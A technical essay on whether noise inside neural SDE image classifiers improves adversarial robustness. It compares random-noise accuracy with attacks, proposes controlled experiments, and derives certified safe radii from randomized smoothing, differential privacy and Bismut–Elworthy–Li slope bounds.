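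Gagliani and colleagues describe the result as resistance to adversarial attacks, by which they mean the random corruptions in the table. *Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers*, an earlier paper from the same research group, also uses the term for random corruptions of the images. Neither is an adversarial example in the usual sense.

The most dramatic figures on random noise come from radio engineering. *Neural Stochastic Differential Equations for Robust and Explainable Analysis* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2023) identified 18 electronic devices from the faint radio signals they leak, converted into images. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

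| Standard deviation of added Gaussian noise | ResNet-50 | Stochastic ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

On clean data the ordinary ResNet was practically perfect and the stochastic one had 94% accuracy, so the noise lowered accuracy by about six points. At the highest noise level the ordinary network appears to have assigned most images to a single device, since it correctly identified 73% of that device's images but with a precision of only 4%.

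The study does not separate training noise from test noise. It also lacks an obvious control, an ordinary ResNet trained on images with added Gaussian noise, which might have done equally well. Jha and colleagues do not claim to have tested adversarial robustness on this data, which they call "an open and interesting problem".

Oh and colleagues tested classifiers on time series with missing values and averaged the accuracy over 30 datasets. Their network with multiplicative noise fell from 72.7% on complete data to 70.3% with 70% of the values missing. A neural controlled differential equation, which is a continuous-time model without noise, fell from 70.9% to 66.5%. However, GRU-ODE, another model without noise, lost only 1.6 points, from 67.1% to 65.5%. A plain neural SDE also lost little, but it started at 52.6%. A model can therefore hold up well under missing data without noise, and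 adding noise doesn't guarantee good accuracy. The values were also deleted at random, which is an easier test than letting an attacker choose them.

### Random corruption and chosen perturbations

A classifier's accuracy under random noise can tell us little about its resistance to attacks. Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 keeps 99% accuracy when every pixel value receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and all images lie at the same distance from the decision boundary. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the classifier's answer. This component also has a standard deviation of 0.5, so 99% accuracy requires a distance of 2.33 × 0.5, or about 1.16.

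The noise has a typical ℓ2 size of 0.5 × √3072, or 27.7, which is almost 24 times the distance to the boundary and would make the images look like static. It does little damage to accuracy because nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of only 1.74 and would leave the images looking almost unchanged, but the attacker can choose the sign of every change. If the classifier's weights are all of similar size, the attack moves every image the full 1.74 towards the boundary, which is enough to cross it.

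In general, a random perturbation of a given ℓ2 size shifts a linear score by about 1/√d as much as the worst perturbation of that size, where d is the number of input values. The worst perturbation therefore shifts the score about 55 times as much for CIFAR-10, and about 388 times as much for the three-channel, 224 by 224 pixel images that Jha and colleagues used. A linear classifier with 99% accuracy on images of that size at a noise level of 0.5 could fail when every input value changes by 0.003.

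Training noise should still give some protection against attacks. Halving the slope of a linear score, with the margin unchanged, halves the effect of both random and chosen perturbations. But chosen perturbations have a much larger effect to begin with, so training can make the network almost immune to random noise while still giving little protection against an attacker. This would explain why the noisy ResNets of Wang and colleagues still needed adversarial training.

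The contrast between Gaussian noise and motion blur in the digit experiment suggests that a nonlinear network can also learn to recognise and filter out a particular kind of corruption, but an attacker's perturbations need not resemble the training noise.

### The same weights with the noise on and off

Comparing three classifiers at the same perturbation limit, two of them with identical weights, would help show whether training noise or test-time noise matters against an attacker.

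| Classifier | Noise in training | Noise at test time | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | no | no | exact gradients |
| Noise-off network | yes | no | exact gradients |
| Averaged classifier | yes | yes | EOT with more and more paths, until accuracy stops falling |

All three attacks need enough steps and restarts, and the evaluator should also try perturbations that fool the noise-off network on the averaged classifier.

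Suppose, with invented numbers, that under attack the neural ODE keeps 20% accuracy and the noise-off network keeps 27%. Suppose also that the averaged classifier keeps 36% when the attacker uses one path per step and 29% when the attacker uses so many that adding more doesn't help. Training noise would then account for 7 points and averaging for 2. The 7-point drop from 36% to 29% would be due to gradient masking.

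Comparing the averaged classifier with the noise-off network will tend to exaggerate how much test noise helps, because noise makes an attack harder to carry out correctly. If the averaged classifier is only slightly more robust, that is weak evidence that averaging helps. If it is no more robust even before the evaluator strengthens the attack, test noise contributes little to its robustness.

Without adversarial training, the accuracy of all three networks may fall to zero at a perturbation limit of 8/255, which would hide any difference between them, so the test should begin with much smaller limits. Differences in clean accuracy can also confuse the comparison. The augmented CIFAR-10 networks of Oganesyan and colleagues would be good candidates because their clean accuracies were nearly equal, at 90.9%, 90.9% and 91.0%.

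The augmented Tiny ImageNet network would be a bad choice for testing the effect of training noise by turning the noise off at test time. With the noise off, it already fails on clean images, so low accuracy under attack would be weak evidence about the weights. Averaging over a fixed set of noise paths would be a better deterministic comparison for this network.

A fourth classifier, trained without noise and given noise only at test time, would complete the design. It would completely isolate the effect of test noise, but adding noise to a network trained without it may reduce clean accuracy a lot, so the noise might have to be very weak.

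Liu and colleagues compared the three main classifiers on clean and corrupted images. Their PGD experiment has no curve for a neural SDE with its noise turned off.

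## Whether noise inside the network can give a proven safe radius

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the predicted class of a particular image. It gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, whereas an attack can give only an upper limit, and it holds even against an attacker who averages over any number of noise paths. For the images it covers, such a proof would settle the dispute about gradient masking. Researchers already know how to get one when noise is added to the image. It is less clear how much of that proof still holds when noise is added along the depth of the network.

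### Noise on the image

Randomized smoothing takes a base classifier's vote over many copies of the image, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning class has probability at least p_A and no other class exceeds p_B, the vote stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

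$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

With two classes, the proven safe radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability of the winning class. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The proof relies on the noise being added to the input, so that noisy copies of the clean image form a Gaussian cloud and noisy copies of the attacked image form the same cloud with its centre moved by δ. Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible base classifier, the one that gives the right class a share p of the first cloud and as little as possible of the second. An argument from the theory of statistical tests shows that this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The right class then gets a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the second cloud, which is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). A classifier with such a boundary changes its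 answer just beyond that distance, so no one can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then draw 100,000 new ones and count how many the network assigns to that class. From that count they calculate a lower confidence bound on p, which they put into the formula. With their usual setting, the certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The table shows the drawbacks of this at σ = 0.25.

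| Noisy copies | Votes for the class | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.867 | 0.28 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.316 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies of an image the same label, the certified radius is less than four standard deviations of the noise. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer ResNet took 15 seconds on a graphics card of the time.

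On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. The larger radii needed more noise, which lowered accuracy on clean images from 67% to 44%. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 1.74, which is too large to certify at σ = 0.25 even if the vote is unanimous.

The theorem allows the base classifier to be random, so it covers a neural SDE with Gaussian noise added to the image. The radius then depends on the σ of the image noise, and the noise inside the network affects it only by changing p. The certificate is valid, but it is not evidence that the noise inside the network improves robustness.

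### Why the proof does not carry over

In a neural SDE, noise is added gradually, while the drift acts from the start. For example, suppose the drift is one-dimensional, f(h) = 5h, with additive noise of σ = 0.1 and a perturbation of 0.1 in the initial state. At depth 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.01, while the perturbation has already grown to 0.105. By depth 1, the perturbation has grown to 14.8 and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 4.7, so the means of the two distributions of final states are 3.2 standard deviations apart. They would be only one standard deviation apart if the same amount of noise had been added at the start.

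With a nonlinear drift, the distributions of final states are no longer Gaussian and can differ in shape as well as position, so the comparison with a flat boundary does not apply to them. A proof has to limit how much the drift can amplify a perturbation before enough noise has accumulated to mask it.

### Noise at one inner layer

PixelDP, an earlier certified defence, solves this problem for noise at a single layer. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) split the network into the layers before the noise and the layers after it. They scale the noise to the sensitivity S of the earlier layers, which is the largest factor by which those layers can enlarge a change to the image.

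The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a framework for releasing statistics without revealing much about any individual record. Pixels take the place of records. If the Gaussian noise has standard deviation

$$\sigma = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/b)}\;\frac{S\,r}{a}, \qquad a \le 1,$$

then a perturbation of size up to r can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor eᵃ plus a small constant b. The layers after the noise cannot weaken this guarantee, however deep they are, because they only process an output that is already noisy. This requires that no skip connection carries clean information past the noise. The prediction is safe up to size r if the averaged scores of the top two classes satisfy

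$$p_A > e^{2a}\,p_B + (1+e^{a})\,b.$$

Lecuyer and colleagues certified 60% accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for ℓ2 perturbations up to 0.1, but lost about nine points of clean accuracy. Their bound is loose. With σ = 0.25, S = 1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it certifies a radius of about 0.10 under the best choice of a and b, while the later theorem of Cohen and colleagues certifies 0.32. The later theorem also applies to the inner layer, where it gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p)/S in pixel space.

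Without an extra constraint, training raises the sensitivity of the early layers until the noise no longer matters, so Lecuyer and colleagues adjust the weights after each update to keep the sensitivity S at 1. They also recommend placing the noise early. Multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a bound on the sensitivity of a deep stack, but this bound becomes looser with every layer, and they found no workable bound for batch normalisation.

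A neural SDE with additive noise fits this scheme if we use only the noise from the first solver step and treat all later steps as part of a random classifier. If the drift has Lipschitz constant L, a first step of length Δt stretches a perturbation by a factor of at most 1 + LΔt and adds noise of size σ√Δt. With L = 5, σ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and Δt = 0.1, the certified radius in the hidden state is 0.027. It falls to 0.012 when Δt = 0.01 and tends to zero as the steps get smaller, so a useful bound has to combine the noise from many steps.

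### Combining the noise from the whole depth

The Bismut–Elworthy–Li formula does this. It expresses the slope of an averaged output in terms of the noise along the path. Let u(h) be the probability that the network gives a certain class when the SDE starts at h, and let g be 1 if the final state belongs to that class and 0 if not. For a small change to h in direction v,

$$\nabla u(h)\cdot v = \mathbb{E}\left[\,g(h_T)\;\frac{1}{\sigma}\int_0^T \omega(s)\,\langle J_s v,\, dB_s\rangle\right]$$

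Here J_s v is what the change has become by depth s on that noise path, and ω is a weight whose integral over the depth is 1. Elworthy and Li's *Formulae for the derivatives of heat semigroups* (2019) gives a short proof for constant ω, and the argument extends to a drift that changes with depth. *Backward Itô-Ventzell and stochastic interpolation formulae* (2019) states the formula for a freely chosen ω.

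The proof starts from Itô's formula, which writes the final output as its expected value plus the accumulated effect of the noise,

$$g(h_T) = u(h_0) + \int_0^T \sigma\,\nabla u_s(h_s)\cdot dB_s,$$

where u_s is the expected output from depth s onwards. Multiply both sides by the weighted noise integral and average over all paths. The first term drops out because the noise has mean zero. The second leaves the integral of ω(s) times the average of ∇u_s(h_s)·J_s v. That average is the same at every depth, namely the slope at the start, and the weights add up to 1.

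The formula contains no derivative of g, so it works for votes as well as scores. (An attacker can also use it to estimate the slope of a vote, which averaging ordinary gradients cannot do.)

A bound on the slope takes three more steps. Subtracting one half from g changes nothing, since the noise integral has mean zero, and leaves a quantity no larger than one half. With additive noise, J_s v obeys an equation without a noise term, so its length is at most e^(Ls) times that of v. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

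$$\lVert\nabla u\rVert \le \frac{1}{2\sigma}\sqrt{\int_0^T \omega(s)^2 e^{2Ls}\,ds}$$

The best weight is proportional to e^(−2Ls), which relies most on the early noise, before the drift has had time to stretch the perturbation. It yields

$$\lVert\nabla u\rVert \le \frac{1}{2\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2L}{1-e^{-2LT}}}$$

With L = 5, T = 1 and σ = 0.1, the slope is at most 15.8. If the class has probability 0.9, an attacker has to move the hidden state by at least (0.9 − 0.5)/15.8 = 0.025 to lower that probability to one half. The constant weight in the original formula would give a slope bound of 235 and a radius of only 0.0017.

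One can do better by using the fact that the slope must be small when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Bakry, Gentil and Ledoux (2012), in *On Harnack inequalities and optimal transportation*, bound the slope of Φ⁻¹(u) instead of u. They prove the result for drifts that are the gradient of some function, and note that one can treat general drifts similarly. In the notation used here, the radius becomes

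$$R = \sigma_{\text{eq}}\,\Phi^{-1}(p), \qquad \sigma_{\text{eq}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-e^{-2LT}}{2L}}$$

This is the randomized smoothing radius with a smaller noise level. A linear drift with a flat decision boundary attains it exactly, so no larger radius can be proven from L, σ, T and p alone. The table compares the two bounds at σ = 0.1, T = 1 and p = 0.9. The last column uses no noise and assumes an averaged score of 0.9 and a final layer whose slope is at most 1, so that the total slope is at most e^L.

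| L | Equivalent noise at the start | Radius from the slope bound | Radius from the sharper bound | Radius from the noise-free slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.066 | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.0027 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.0000000008 |

Noise inside the network can therefore give a proven radius. This radius is far larger than the one from the noise-free bound when the drift has a large L, but smaller when L is small. The noise-free bound also holds for the averaged score of the noisy network, because additive noise cancels from the perturbation equation, so a defender who averages scores can use the larger of the two radii.

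Even if the first convolution block does not enlarge perturbations, the radius of 0.041 is still only about one forty-third of the 1.74 needed to cover the 8/255 limit. It covers a change of one brightness level in only about a hundred of the 3,072 pixel values. Certifying 1.74 with L = 5 and p = 0.9 would require a σ of about 4.3, and a network seems unlikely to keep 90% of its votes under that much noise.

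More depth does not help much either. At L = 5, half of the equivalent variance comes from the first 7% of the depth and 99% from the first 46%, so the noise in the second half contributes almost nothing to the guarantee. Putting the same total variance into the initial state would raise the radius from 0.041 to 0.128, provided that the vote share stayed at 0.9. For these guarantees, the best place to add noise is at or near the input, as randomized smoothing and PixelDP do.

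### What the bound requires

The certificate requires a proven upper limit on L, and an estimate from sampled images is not enough. The usual method multiplies limits for the layers inside the drift, which Cohen and colleagues describe as very loose for expressive networks. A loose limit shrinks the radius less here than in a noise-free bound, since an estimate of L that is four times too high only halves the radius. Overestimating the limit for the first convolution block has a larger effect, because the radius in pixels is inversely proportional to that limit.

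The formula also describes the exact SDE, whereas a user runs a numerical solver. One remedy is to bound the difference between their output distributions. *Shifted Composition III* (2024) develops such bounds for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, by introducing a third process that links the SDE to the solver. By a standard inequality, a divergence of 0.0002 limits the error in any class probability to 0.01. This error can reduce the margin at both the clean and the attacked image, so the margin of 0.4 would shrink to 0.38.

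It is simpler to certify the discretised network. Each Euler–Maruyama step stretches a perturbation by at most 1 + LΔt and then adds Gaussian noise, and the inequality that Bakry and colleagues use for continuous noise also works for one such step. Chaining N steps gives

$$\sigma_{\text{eq}}^2 = \sigma^2\Delta t\,\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{(1+L\Delta t)^{2k}}$$

In the running example, the certified radius is 0.036 with ten solver steps and 0.032 with four, with no solver error left to account for. The user still has to estimate p by sampling, as in randomized smoothing, and each sample requires a full run of the solver.

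The most restrictive condition is that the noise must reach every direction of the hidden state. Elworthy and Li require the diffusion matrix to have a bounded inverse, and multiplicative and dropout-type noise both fail this requirement because they can vanish. Where dropout-type noise vanishes, the residual connection carries the attacker's change past it, which is the bypass that PixelDP forbids. A better proof cannot always remove this obstacle. In the earlier example with purely multiplicative noise, the averaged classifier jumps at zero, so no finite slope bound can hold for it.

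If one Brownian motion drives all coordinates, multiplicative noise pushes the state only along the state's own direction and leaves thousands of other directions without noise. The stability corollary guarantees decay on almost every path in this case. The slope bound needs independent noise in every coordinate, and the corollary's method does not guarantee decay for an image classifier with that kind of noise, so the two theorems support different designs.

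Sometimes the drift spreads noise from a few directions into the rest. *Derivative Formula and Applications for Degenerate Diffusion Semigroups* (2011) solves a control problem to derive explicit slope bounds for a class of equations with this property. But the paper explains that the formula is usually less explicit when some directions have no noise, which makes such bounds hard to obtain. A trained convolutional drift is unlikely to have the required structure.

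A designer could instead keep state-dependent noise and add a floor. *Unadjusted Langevin algorithm with multiplicative noise* (2020) gives the formula for noise that depends on the state but never falls below a positive minimum. Suppose that each coordinate has its own noise, that its size is at least σ₀, and that it changes with that coordinate at a rate of at most κ. The mean square of J_s v can then grow at a rate of 2L + κ², and the earlier argument gives

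$$\lVert\nabla u\rVert \le \frac{1}{2\sigma_0}\sqrt{\frac{2L+\kappa^2}{1-e^{-(2L+\kappa^2)T}}}$$

In this bound only the floor helps the defender, and a stronger dependence on the state makes the guarantee worse.

The earlier bound on capped differences can still give a multiplicative-noise network without a floor a proven safe radius, if the slope of its final layer is known. But with one shared Brownian motion, a margin of 0.4 and a final-layer slope of at most 1, that radius is larger than the noise-free one only when σ exceeds about 1.35.

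### Published certificates

Certified radii for neural SDE classifiers are hard to find in the literature, and there may be none. Liu and colleagues offer a stability analysis but no radius. Wang and colleagues distinguish their method from randomized smoothing, and their regularity theorems give no computable radius. The formulas for constant noise would apply to EnResNet only if someone fixed its noise level at test time.

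The most closely related methods get their certificates from noise added to the image. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) studies networks that apply one layer repeatedly until the hidden state stops changing. Finding that state for every noisy copy of the image is slow, so the method uses a faster approximation. It tests how often the approximation votes for the winning class when the standard network would not, and deducts those votes before calculating the radius. If the limit on such errors were 1%, for instance, 90,000 votes would count as 89,100. A neural SDE with noise on the image could use the same correction to certify predictions made with an accurate solver, using votes computed with a coarser one.

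*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) proves a safe radius for a classifier built from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The classifier adds noise to the image at many levels and chooses the class for which the model best reconstructs the original. The paper first derives a radius from a Lipschitz bound on the class scores. Because a tighter Lipschitz bound was difficult to derive, the paper then modifies the classifier to accept noisy images and uses randomized smoothing to certify a larger radius.
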